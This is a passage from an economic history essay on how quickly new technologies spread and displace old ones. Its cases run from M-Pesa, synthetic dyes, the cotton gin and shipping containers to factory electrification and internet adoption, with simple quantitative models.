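### M-Pesa and the Kenyan crisis of 2008

M-Pesa is a service for sending money by mobile phone, which Kenya's largest phone company, Safaricom, launched in March 2007. By January 2010 it had 9 million customers, or 40 per cent of Kenyan adults (Mas and Radcliffe, 2010, *Mobile Payments go Viral*). After the disputed election of December 2007, violence killed about 1,200 people and displaced 350,000 (Iazzolino, *The power of the networks, networks of power*). A popular explanation for M-Pesa's growth, repeated by Ward (2016) in *How Kenya Became a Leader in Mobile Money*, is that Kenyans could no longer send cash home by bus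 during this crisis and turned to their phones.

Some evidence supports this. The World's *Cell phone credit shortage in Kenya* (2013) reported that most places to collect wired money had closed and that people used phone credit as a kind of currency. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Mobile phone-based cash transfers* describes how the charity Concern Worldwide used M-Pesa to pay cash aid in the remote Kerio Valley. Morawczynski (2016), who did fieldwork in Kenya, reported that M-Pesa became an important tool for displaced people and changed how they sent money.

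The number of users, however, was rising quickly before the violence began:

| Date | Registered users | Average increase per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | 268,000 | |
| November 2007 | 1.1 million | about 210,000 |
| March 2008 | 2.1 million | about 240,000 |
| March 2009 | 6.2 million | about 340,000 |

The July figure comes from Morawczynski's *Examining the Adoption, Usage and Outcomes of Mobile Money Services* (2010), the November figure from Mbiti and Weil, and the later ones from Retail Banker International (2009). In these figures, growth in the period that includes the crisis looks like part of a steady acceleration. However, LIRNEasia's *Safaricom Archives*, a collection of posts by a research organisation, gives just over 450,000 customers for October 2007, which would mean that growth sped up sharply at about the time of the crisis. That figure may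 count only people who were using the service, while the others count everyone who had registered.

The violence also did M-Pesa some harm. Many shops that sold phone credit closed, and Safaricom recruited M-Pesa agents from among such shops. Safaricom lost $6.2 million in revenue and had to send credit vouchers to rural areas by helicopter.

Mas and Radcliffe give more weight to conditions in Kenya and to Safaricom's decisions. Many men worked in the cities and sent money to families in the countryside, usually by hand or by bus. Safaricom had about 80 per cent of the mobile market, and it launched M-Pesa nationwide with 750 shops where customers could deposit or withdraw cash. Registration and deposits were free, which lowered c. Customers could send money to people who had not registered, so the service was useful even when few others had it, which raised a. Both changes lower the tipping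 point. In the earlier example, if a rises to 4 and c stays at 5, the tipping point falls from 30 to 10 per cent. If c also falls to 4.5, the tipping point falls to 5 per cent.

*Designing Mobile Money Services* (Mas and Morawczynski, 2009) reports that a Tanzanian version of M-Pesa, launched in April 2008, took about a year to reach 100,000 customers. The Kenyan service had reached ten times as many before Kenya's crisis started, although Tanzania's slower growth is sometimes given as a reason to credit the crisis. The violence probably won M-Pesa some users and showed others what it could do, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the service's growth.

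### When use falls back

People in all these cases could switch quickly because others had already built the technology and installed most of what it needed. In India, part of this was missing for debit cards. They were as good a substitute for cash as the app, but a shop needed a terminal and had to pay fees to accept them. During the cash shortage, people who already had cards used them more, but Crouzet and colleagues found no clear rise in the number of new cards. The shortage did lead many new shops to start using the app.

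A temporary shock may not bring lasting change even when the technology is cheap and familiar, as online shopping was in 2020. When the pandemic closed shops, online shopping's share of American retail sales rose from about 12 to more than 16 per cent within a few months. Some companies expected the increase to last, and Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online shops for retailers, hired heavily as a result. By 2022 the share had fallen to between 14 and 15 per cent, roughly where its earlier growth would have taken it anyway. Shopify cut about a tenth of its staff that July, and its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, admitted that his expectation had been wrong.

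Most shoppers had already bought things online before 2020, so they had less to learn than the London commuters. They also didn't face the Indian shopkeepers' coordination problem, because the large online shops already had plenty of customers. The pandemic only made physical shops harder to use, and people went back to them when they reopened.

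## Cheaper substitutes that displaced whole industries within years

A fall in the cost of a substitute usually lasts, unlike a pandemic or a cash shortage. Buyers who switch therefore have no reason to go back, and the old trade can lose nearly all its customers within a decade or two.

### Break-even prices

Each buyer has a break-even price for a substitute. Above that price they stay with the old product, and below it they switch. Buyers use a product in different ways, so their break-even prices differ. Suppose the old product costs 100, and buyers' break-even prices follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the substitute costs p, the share of buyers who switch is

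share = Φ((100 − p) / 10)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula gives these shares:

| Price of the substitute | Share of buyers who switch |
|---|---|
| 130 | 0.1% |
| 120 | 2% |
| 110 | 16% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 90 | 84% |
| 80 | 98% |

A fall in price from 110 to 90, or 18 per cent, raises the share who switch from 16 to 84 per cent.

A steady fall in a substitute's price can look like a sudden collapse of the old trade. Suppose the substitute starts at 200 and its makers cut the price by 5 every year. After sixteen years the price is 120 and only 2 per cent of buyers have switched. Eight years later it is 80 and 98 per cent have switched. Sellers of the old product who watched only their own sales would notice little change for the first sixteen years, then lose almost all their buyers over the next eight.

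The speed depends on how alike the buyers are. With a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, the same fall from 110 to 90 would raise the share only from 37 to 63 per cent. Unlike India's shopkeepers, these buyers do not need to watch one another, because the substitute's value to each of them does not depend on how many others use it.

Sellers of the old product can respond by cutting their price. If they cut it by 10, the price at which each buyer would switch to the substitute also falls by about 10, and a substitute priced at 90 wins half the buyers instead of 84 per cent. But if the substitute keeps getting cheaper by 5 a year, the cut delays the loss of buyers by only two years, and the sellers cannot keep selling below cost.

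### Alizarin and madder

Alizarin gives the root of the madder plant its red colour. In a talk reported in HackerNoon's *The Alizarine Industry*, the Manchester dye manufacturer Ivan Levinstein put the yearly madder crop at 70,000 tons, worth £3.15 million. Britain used about a third of it.

In 1868 chemists showed that alizarin, the dye in madder, derives from anthracene, a component of coal tar. In June 1869 the English chemist William Perkin and the German company BASF filed patents for the same method one day apart. The first way of making alizarin was expensive, but a second one that needed no bromine cut the cost sharply (Rzepa, 2018). According to the Open University, Perkin's company alone was soon making more than 400 tonnes a year at less than half the price of the natural dye, and the madder industry died "almost overnight".

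The collapse took longer than one night. British patents then lasted fourteen years, so Levinstein's talk, given about two months before the 1869 patents expired, dates from about 1883. By then farmers no longer grew madder for dye. Perkin's output of 400 tonnes is also hard to interpret. Madder root contains only 1 or 2 per cent alizarin, so the yearly crop held perhaps 700 to 1,400 tons of it. Perkin's alizarin would have replaced a large part of that if it was pure, but makers often sold alizarin as a 20 per cent paste, and 400 tonnes of paste would hold only 80 tonnes of dye.

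In *Colouring markets*, Engel (2012) uses British and German price and trade data to argue that synthetic dyes rose later and more slowly than most historians assume. In his view, they did not reach the mass market until the 1880s, and even then they were no cheaper than the main natural dyes. He attributes their success to their makers' better business organisation. His data are stronger evidence on the whole dye market than a few figures for one company, but the madder crop still fell from millions of pounds in value in the 1860s to almost nothing by about 1883. His argument is also a reason for caution with the break-even model. A dyer may pay more for a dye that is easier to buy or more consistent, which raises the break-even price and lets a substitute win without being cheaper.

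### Indigo: 32 years of research and ten years of displacement

Synthetic indigo took far longer to develop. *Plantation science* (Kumar 2007) traces the research to 1865, when the German chemist Adolf Baeyer began work on the dye. Baeyer made indigo in the laboratory in 1878 and by a different method in 1880. That year BASF began selling a printing dye made by the second method, but it cost twice as much as natural indigo and few printers bought it.

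In 1890 Carl Heumann of the Zurich Polytechnic found a method of making indigo from naphthalene, which was cheap and abundant in coal tar. BASF and its rival Hoechst bought the rights and spent seven more years developing the method. BASF began selling synthetic indigo in July 1897, and Hoechst soon followed. BASF's *Who we are* puts the company's investment at 17 years of research and 18 million gold marks, more than its share capital.

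The plantations of Bihar, in north-eastern India, then lost their market quickly. The table gives exports of natural indigo as reported by Singh (2017), in *The Political Economy of Indigo farming in India and Champaran Satyagraha*:

| Year | Natural indigo, in hundredweight |
|---|---|
| 1896–97 | 169,523 |
| 1898–99 | 135,187 |
| 1901–02 | 89,750 |
| 1906–07 | 35,102 |
| 1909–10 | 18,061 |
| 1912–13 | 11,857 |

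Singh labels the figures up to 1902 as the London market and the later ones as exports from India. If both count Indian exports, as the rupee values for the earlier years suggest, the trade fell by 79 per cent in ten years and 93 per cent in sixteen. Kumar's figures for Calcutta, the main port, agree closely, with exports falling within a decade to less than a fifth of their 1895–96 level.

Lower prices did not stop the planters' decline. Between 1896–97 and 1901–02, the average value of a hundredweight fell by 20 per cent, but the quantity still fell by 47 per cent. The planters also opened five laboratories and experiment stations between 1898 and 1904, and by 1903 their researchers had found a Javanese plant that yielded 50 per cent more dye than the local one. Meanwhile, the German companies kept cutting their own costs.

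According to Kumar, in *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo*, a London broker reported that in 1907 a pound of synthetic indigo, 20 per cent pure, sold for 9 pence, while a pound of plantation indigo, 63 per cent pure, sold for 36 pence. Plantation indigo therefore cost 57 pence per pound of pure colour, 27 per cent more than the 45 pence for synthetic indigo.

The planters replied that the other substances in their dye also helped to colour cloth. Their chemist, Cyril Bergtheil, dyed matching pieces of woollen serge at a mill in Cawnpore with equal amounts of pure colour from natural and synthetic dye, and reported that the natural dye gave a deeper shade. Kumar does not report how much deeper it was. Natural indigo would have had to give about 27 per cent more colour to justify its price. Some wool dyers evidently thought the deeper shade worth paying for, so they would switch only at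 a lower synthetic price than other buyers would accept. By 1915, 90 per cent of the world's dyers and printers had switched to synthetic indigo.

German supplies to Britain dwindled during the First World War, and British dyers briefly returned to asking for plantation indigo, but they wanted it as a paste of fixed strength like the German product. The planters' attempt to supply this failed after a bad harvest in 1918–19. Plantation indigo was also still more expensive than synthetic indigo, and dyers switched to the synthetic product once British factories began to make it.

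### The cotton gin

The cotton gin of 1793 was a much simpler invention than synthetic indigo. Its rotating teeth pulled cotton fibre through gaps too narrow for the seeds, and brushes then swept the fibre off the teeth. According to DPLA's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery*, people had previously removed the seeds by hand, and this slow work limited how much cotton planters could sell. The usual estimate is that one person could clean about a pound of fibre a day by hand and about 50 with a small gin.

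Before the cotton gin, Britain's new spinning machines already needed far more cotton than the country's suppliers could send, and a Liverpool firm had imported the first seven bales of American cotton in 1785, according to Bay Path University's *Cotton is King*. The gin removed the one obstacle that kept American growers from supplying these existing machines, and at first it displaced no rival industry.

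The table shows cotton output and the number of enslaved people in the United States. The cotton figures up to 1830 come from Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves*, those for 1840 and 1850 from official statistics, and the last from UNCG Libraries' *The Cotton Kingdom and Cotton Production in the Deep South (1820-1860)* (2021). The numbers of enslaved people come from the federal census.

| Year | Cotton output, in bales | Enslaved people |
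|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,135 | 0.70 million |
| 1800 | 73,145 | 0.89 million |
| 1810 | 177,638 | 1.19 million |
| 1820 | 334,378 | 1.54 million |
| 1830 | 731,452 | 2.01 million |
| 1840 | about 1.35 million | 2.49 million |
| 1850 | about 2.13 million | 3.20 million |
| 1860 | 3.84 million | 3.95 million |

Eli Whitney thought his cotton gin might help to end slavery because it saved so much labour, according to Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004). A rough calculation shows why it did the opposite. Suppose one person picks enough cotton in a day to give 15 pounds of clean fibre. Cleaning it by hand takes another 15 days, so the whole job takes 16 days. With a gin that cleans 50 pounds a day, it takes 1.3. Planters would have needed fewer workers to produce the same amount of cotton, but they needed more once output rose more than twelvefold, and it rose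 23-fold between 1790 and 1800 alone. Picking was still done by hand, and its share of the labour in this example rose from 6 per cent to 77 per cent.

The number of enslaved people grew by 23 to 33 per cent in every decade, with no sharp acceleration after the cotton gin, so the totals alone are weak evidence of its effect. Enslavers' actions are clearer evidence. They moved or sold roughly a million people from the older states to the new cotton lands, from which the government had driven Native Americans. They also made people work longer and harder, according to Searchable Museum's *King Cotton*. The average price of an enslaved person rose from $600 to $1,800, according to UNCG Libraries. Cotton rose from less than 5 per cent of American exports in 1790 to more than 57 per cent in 1860.

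The gin was one of several causes, along with British demand, new land and better varieties of cotton. But planters could not have taken advantage of the others on this scale while each pound took a day to clean.

### The shipping container

On 26 April 1956 the *Ideal X*, a converted tanker, carried 58 containers from Newark to Houston for the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006) puts the cost of loading the ship at less than 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship. Despite the saving, not all shipping lines switched within a few years, because factors other than price also mattered.

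Containers saved a lot of money because ports were the most expensive part of a journey. Before containers, ports accounted for 49 per cent of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy in France, and the ocean crossing for 24 per cent, according to an estimate cited in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015). Dockers loaded and unloaded barrels, sacks and crates one at a time, and ships often spent two-thirds of their working time in port. In Britain and Europe, containers raised the cargo that one docker handled in an hour from 1.7 tons in 1965 to 30 tons in 1970–71.

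International services began only in 1966, ten years after McLean's first voyage. One reason for the delay was that companies used containers of different sizes. McLean's were 35 feet long, the most that American highways allowed, while others chose much smaller boxes that forklifts could stack. Cranes that a port bought for one size might not handle another. The US Federal Maritime Board set standard sizes in 1961. The International Organization for Standardization adopted its own in 1964 and added rules for strength and lifting in 1965.

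Ports had to rebuild to handle shipping containers. New York and London were reluctant to spend heavily on an unproven method, so shipping lines often had to use small ports and install their own cranes. Newark, Oakland, Tilbury and Felixstowe took trade from the old docks of New York, San Francisco, London and Liverpool.

Bernhofen and colleagues tracked when 157 countries began handling containers at a port or railway terminal. Thirty had done so by 1970 and 61 by 1976. The total reached 122 in 1983, and the other 35 countries still had no container facilities in 1990. Once a rich country had built these facilities, container use rose quickly. In Britain, the share of suitable cargo that travelled in containers rose from 20 per cent in 1967 to about 80 per cent in 1973. Japan made a similar shift in the 1970s.

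The effect of containers on trade is much harder to measure. Bernhofen and colleagues compared trade between countries that both had container facilities with trade between pairs that did not. After fifteen years, the container pairs traded about 1,240 per cent more among 22 industrial countries and about 900 per cent more among all countries. These estimates are too large to take as the effect on total trade, since world trade grew only about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990. The method also gives a tiny trade flow the same weight as a large one. In the worldwide sample, trade between the container pairs was already growing faster before they had containers, so the estimate partly reflects growth that had other causes.

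The researchers put more trust in a different comparison, between goods that fit in containers and goods that did not, within the same pairs of countries. They sorted the goods using a German engineering study from 1968. Among industrial countries, trade in the goods that fit grew by 17 per cent more. When the researchers corrected the list with American data on what ships carried in containers in 2003, the difference rose to as much as 85 per cent over ten years. This comparison misses any benefit that better ports brought to all goods, so the full effect was probably larger than 17 per cent, though almost certainly far below 1,240 per cent.

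### Why the dyes spread faster than the container

The makers of synthetic indigo spent decades finding a cheap production method and built the factories themselves before they sold any. Dyers could then try a small amount in their existing vats and go back to plantation indigo if it disappointed. Much of the slow work on container shipping, by contrast, came after the first voyage and fell to ports, railways and trucking firms that McLean did not control.

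A port also had to judge how many ships would use a new terminal. Suppose it spends $6 a ton to handle loose cargo at its existing berths. A container terminal costs $1 a ton to run, plus fixed costs of $4 a ton when it is full, for a total of $5. If the terminal is only a quarter full, the fixed costs rise to $16 a ton and the total to $17. It has to be at least 80 per cent full to cost no more than the old method. Before there were standards, a port could hardly expect that much traffic, because its cranes might not suit another shipping line's containers. Factory owners faced a similar problem with electricity, since they had to redesign their buildings before the motors paid off.

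The break-even model works well when the substitute is the same product for the same buyers, as synthetic indigo nearly was. When buyers have to build something first, their break-even prices also depend on the cost of building and on their guesses about what others will do. Change is then much slower, even at a low price, and the early adopters may be newcomers such as Felixstowe that have no old facilities to protect.

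### Who lost work

Madder growers could plant other crops on the same land, and some were in trouble before synthetic alizarin arrived. According to *Technology in decline* (Travis, Hornix and colleagues, 1992), Dutch growers were already losing their leading position early in the nineteenth century to France, where producers had moved to industrial methods.

The Indian indigo trade employed some 700 Englishmen and 1.5 million local people, according to a magazine article that Singh cites. As the trade shrank, the English planters moved into other businesses and the peasants turned to other crops. In the Champaran district, landlords and planters had obliged tenants to grow indigo on three-twentieths of their land for very little pay, and planters now passed their losses on to the tenants through higher rents and cash charges. Tenants refused to grow indigo after 1908, and some killed planters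 and managers. Mohandas Gandhi came to Champaran in 1917 to take up their case, and a law of 1918 abolished the obligation, some twenty years after indigo exports began to decline.

Most dock work disappeared as cargo moved into containers. Levinson reports that Manhattan employers hired dockers for 1.4 million days of work in 1963–64 and about 127,000 in 1975–76, a fall of 91 per cent. Some of that work moved across the harbour to New Jersey, but container terminals there needed far fewer people per ton. Britain had more than 60,000 registered dockers in the mid-1960s and fewer than 10,000 by 1989.

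Dockers, unlike the peasants of Champaran, had strong unions. On the American west coast, a 1960 agreement let employers bring in machines in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. New York's dockers won a guaranteed yearly income later in the decade, and many British dockers took payments to leave. These deals protected men who already had the job, but their sons, who in many port districts would have followed them onto the docks, had to find other work.

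## Electricity in factories: why the gains took about forty years

Factories had to rebuild before they gained much from electricity, as ports did with containers. Some factories had electric motors from the early 1880s, but the large gains in output came only in the 1920s, after many manufacturers had stopped simply swapping steam engines for motors and had put a motor on each machine.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

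In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineering journals of the time to trace how factories changed. In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and workers had to keep oiling them and tightening the belts. When the engine or a shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped. Engineers estimated that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

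At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts, so nothing on the factory floor had to change. Small firms saved money this way because small steam engines wasted fuel. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* cites an 1891 lecture in which the engineer Louis Bell reported that engines of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, while engines of 500 to 1,000 horsepower needed as little as 1.5 pounds. Large factories usually gained nothing unless a motor let them use cheap water power from some distance away.

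During the 1890s some firms adopted "group drive", dividing their machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Firms with group drive could shut down one workshop while the others ran, and they typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal. A breakdown stopped one workshop instead of the whole building. Many owners also paid less for fire insurance, because belts no longer had to pass through holes in the floors. But firms had to buy and wire the motors and rearrange their machines into workshops. Many also built their own power stations, which in 1909 still supplied 64 per cent of the motor capacity in factories.

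In the last step, called unit drive, each machine had its own motor. This eliminated the shafts, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could move through the space where the belts had hung, the air was cleaner and the lighting better, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area.

Unit drive also needed far more motor capacity. Suppose ten lathes each need up to 5 horsepower but together rarely draw more than 10. One motor of about 10 horsepower can drive them as a group, while separate motors must total 50. Devine reports that separate motors often had five to seven times the capacity of a single group motor. Owners recovered some of this extra cost because roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts. But they needed machine tools built to take a motor, and often a new building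 to get the full benefit.

### Small savings in energy, large gains in output

Fuel or electricity usually made up between 0.5 and 3 per cent of production costs, so cutting coal use by a quarter lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent. Devine estimates that all the costs of driving machinery, including equipment and maintenance, probably came to about 5 per cent, so even free power would have made little difference to most manufacturers.

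The larger benefit was more output from the same factory. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A 25 per cent rise in output cuts the cost of labour and machinery per item by a fifth. If labour and machinery make up half of total costs, the firm saves 10 per cent overall, more than ten times what it saves on coal.

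Crocker was not neutral, since he had co-founded a company that made electric motors. The manufacturers who described their results at engineering meetings were probably pleased with them, but some had no motors to sell. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the old system.

### Factory electrification and the productivity surge of the 1920s

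In Devine's figures for American manufacturing, the electric share of factory drive rose alongside productivity. The two productivity columns are index numbers, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 187 | 49 |
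| 1929 | 78.4% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1919 and 1929 factories raised their output by 64 per cent while hours of work fell by 5 per cent. Output per unit of capital had halved over the previous forty years, but rose by about half during this decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link this reversal to electrification, which let firms build lighter, single-storey buildings without shafts, keep their machines busier, and buy power instead of owning engines.

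Productivity of labour and capital together rose by 76 per cent over the decade, and its growth quickened in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. A cause common to most of manufacturing explains so broad a rise better than inventions in a few industries. Electricity was one such cause, but there were others. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and after 1920 industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years before. Employers hired more selectively and lost fewer workers. Managers also reorganised production in ways that depended only partly on electricity. In the early 1920s, Ford cut the time it took to turn ore at the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

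David found that the spread of motors on individual tools (unit drive) was strongly associated with the productivity surge. This association cannot separate the effect of electricity from that of higher wages or better management, but Crocker's figures allow a rough estimate. If every factory had switched to unit drive during the 1920s and gained 20 to 30 per cent, the switch would account for between a third and just under half of the 76 per cent rise, measured in logarithms. The share would be smaller if many factories had already switched by 1919 or had still not switched by 1929, and larger if later adopters, with better machine tools and newer buildings, gained more than early ones.

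The surge also looks less sudden over a longer period. In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) separated the trend in output per worker from the business cycle. They found that the American trend quickened between 1906 and 1924, by about 1 percentage point a year, and then held steady at the higher rate. By this account, the gains began when motors supplied less than a quarter of factory power, and some of the jump in the 1920s was a rebound from the poor years around the war. Devine's figures are consistent with this. Output per hour grew by only 1.1 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919, then by 5.6 per cent a year in the next decade. Over both decades it grew by 3.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.4 per cent over the previous two.

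### The productivity J-curve

Some of the early gains may also have existed without appearing in the statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson make this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm pays workers to redesign its production or train staff, the statistics count their hours as an input but mostly do not count the new design or skills as output, although these are an investment like a new machine. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level while firms are investing. Later, when the investment helps to produce goods, the statistics count the whole increase as productivity growth because they never recorded the investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

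Suppose a factory has 100 workers, each making one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the plant instead of making goods. Then those ten return to production, and the 100 workers together make 110 units a year.

| Year | Workers redesigning | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
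| 2 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 110 | 110 | 107 |

Without the redesign, the ten workers could have made 20 more units of goods. If investors normally earn 15 per cent a year, 3 of the 10 extra units in year 3 are an ordinary return on those 20, and the other 7 are the true gain in productivity. The statistics first show productivity falling by 10 per cent, which did not happen, and then rising by 22 per cent in one year, when the true rise was 7 per cent. If firms keep redesigning at a steady pace, the two errors can cancel out.

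Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9 per cent above the official figure.

The J-curve can explain only a small part of electricity's delay. David and Wright put productivity growth in American manufacturing at 0.7 per cent a year between 1889 and 1909. If the true rate was 2 per cent and the gap came from redesign work that wasn't counted as output, that work would have had to reach about 23 per cent of everything manufacturers produced by 1909. This is hard to believe when motors supplied only a quarter of factory power and mostly drove groups of machines through shafts. The later overstatement of productivity growth was probably small too. If redesign took 5 per cent of output in 1919 and none in 1929, ending it would have accounted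 for only about 0.5 of the more than 5 percentage points of measured annual growth.

### Evidence from individual factories, regions and countries

For a long time, economists had to work mostly with industry totals, because the factory-by-factory records of the American manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses North Carolina's state reports, which give figures for individual factories between 1905 and 1926. Other researchers compare places with and without cheap hydroelectric power. Martin Fiszbein, Jeanne Lafortune, Ethan Lewis and José Tessada found productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing before the 1920s. Stefan Leknes and Jørgen Modalsli, in *Who Benefited from Industrialization?* (2020), found that Norwegian municipalities with hydroelectric plants moved from farming to industry faster than others between 1891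 and 1920.

Early local gains are consistent with a late national surge. If a tenth of industry adopts unit drive over twenty years and each factory gains 25 per cent, average productivity rises by 2.5 per cent. That is little more than 0.1 per cent a year, too small to notice in national figures. However, the local gains are evidence against the idea that each factory had to wait decades for its own investment to pay off.

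Britain's experience suggests the supply of power mattered. Small local companies supplied most of its electricity until Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright report that productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, and was faster after 1929 than before. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. British firms needed less time because they could copy methods American firms had already worked out.

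Britain still gained much less than the United States from the same technology. David and Wright attribute the difference partly to the workforce. American employers could hire large numbers of high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and little had replaced them.

Ristuccia and Solomou found a similar acceleration in Japan, where output per worker in manufacturing grew by 0.9 per cent a year from 1896 to 1927 and by 3.1 per cent from 1927 to 1938. Germany is the exception among their four countries. Its output per worker grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1925 to 1938, but it had grown almost as fast from 1902 to 1913. The war and its aftermath had also set German industry back so far that this growth did not return it to its earlier trend.

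### Redesign, the price of power, or too few users?

Manufacturers could design factories around electric power well before the 1920s. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a plant in Connecticut with workshops in six wings, a layout that long shafts and belts from the main building could hardly have served. But few manufacturers were willing to scrap a working power system for the same freedom of layout, and David and Wright consider this the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Utilities also found it easier to sell power to firms building new factories than to those that already made their own.

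Power was also expensive for small firms. According to David, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, compared with an average of 7 per cent a year from 1899 to 1948. At the slower rate, the price would take more than fifty years to halve, rather than about ten. Utilities charged less after about 1914, as they replaced steam engines with large steam turbines and connected more customers to each station. By 1919 they supplied power to 57 per cent of the motor capacity in factories.

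Many large firms generated their own electricity by 1909 and still ran their machines in groups, so the price of power cannot fully explain the delay. Firms were slow to adopt unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, partly because many machine tools were not yet designed for it. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Engineers also disagreed about whether unit drive was worth the extra motors, and a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for some work in 1926.

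The productivity figures rose late mainly because too few factories used unit drive before the war. Replacing equipment that still worked was expensive, and the price of power delayed small firms in particular. Both obstacles shrank at about the same time, as power became cheaper and manufacturers in the 1920s invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around motors from the start. No one collected national figures on unit drive, so it is impossible to measure exactly how much each obstacle contributed.

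### Why steam took longer still

Factories could adopt steam with less rebuilding than electricity required. Devine notes that American manufacturers who switched from water to steam before 1870 kept their shafts, belts and factory layouts. Yet steam in Britain took about twice as long as electricity to raise productivity, which suggests that redesign was not the only cause of delay.

Crafts attributes much of this to the engines themselves, which reached their potential only when high-pressure steam spread after 1850. Drawing on Crafts's work, Kishtainy adds that the industries using steam were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on overall growth. If capital earned a third of national income in 1830, steam engines, which made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital, earned about 0.5 per cent of that income. Doubling the number of engines in ten years would have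 added less than 0.04 percentage points a year to growth.

Steam required large changes beyond installing engines, such as moving workers from their homes into factories. But a technology that starts out inefficient and is useful to few industries can take decades to affect national output, even when its users have little to rebuild.

### Farms waited for power lines

Farms had a simpler problem than factories. Farmers could use electric lights or water pumps without a new building, but they needed a power line to the farm. If a mile of line cost $1,500, that would be $30 per home in a town with fifty homes along it, but $500 per farm in the country with three farms along it. Private utilities therefore left most of the countryside unconnected. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between cities and farm households at more than thirty years,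 citing research by Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini.

In 1935 only about one American farm in eight had electricity. That year the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made loans mainly to cooperatives that farmers set up to build their own lines. By 1950 more than three-quarters of farms had power.

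## The internet and mobile phones: spreading over networks already in place

Farmers waited decades for a power line, but by the mid-1990s about 94 per cent of American homes had a telephone, so internet providers could reach them over existing lines. Mobile phones needed new masts but no wire to each house. The services that needed the least new construction spread fastest.

### What each service could reuse

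Dial-up internet required a computer, an account with a provider and a modem, which turned data into sounds that a telephone line could carry. Many homes already had a computer. Census Bureau surveys from August 2000 found a computer in 51 per cent of American households and internet access in 41.5 per cent, so roughly four in five homes with a computer were online. The internet could not spread much further until more people bought computers, which had taken 22 years to reach 40 per cent of homes.

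To offer broadband, cable companies had to rebuild their television networks so that signals could travel both ways. Telephone companies had to install equipment in their exchanges, and their service worked only within about three miles of an exchange.

Smartphones could use existing masts, contracts and phone numbers, although operators had to upgrade the masts to carry more data. The first mobile phones had no existing masts to use, but they could call anyone with a landline.

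| Service in the United States | On sale from | Main new requirement | Reached about 40 per cent | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 1983 | Masts and radio licences | 2000 | 17 |
| Dial-up internet | 1995 | Modem and account | 2000 | 5 |
| Broadband at home | 1996 | Rebuilt lines and exchanges | 2006 | 10 |
| Smartphone | 2007 | Handset | 2011 | 4 |

The broadband and smartphone figures come from Pew Research Center surveys of adults. The mobile phone figures are subscriptions per 100 people, reported by the industry association CTIA. The dial-up figure counts households, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The smartphone's speed depends on counting from the iPhone. If the count started in 1996, when Nokia sold a phone with email and a web browser, the wait would be fifteen years.

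These services differed in pricing as well as construction. American telephone companies did not usually charge by the minute for local calls, and the largest dial-up provider, AOL, introduced a flat fee of $19.95 a month in December 1996. In much of Europe, people paid the telephone company for every minute they spent online.

### Masts instead of wires

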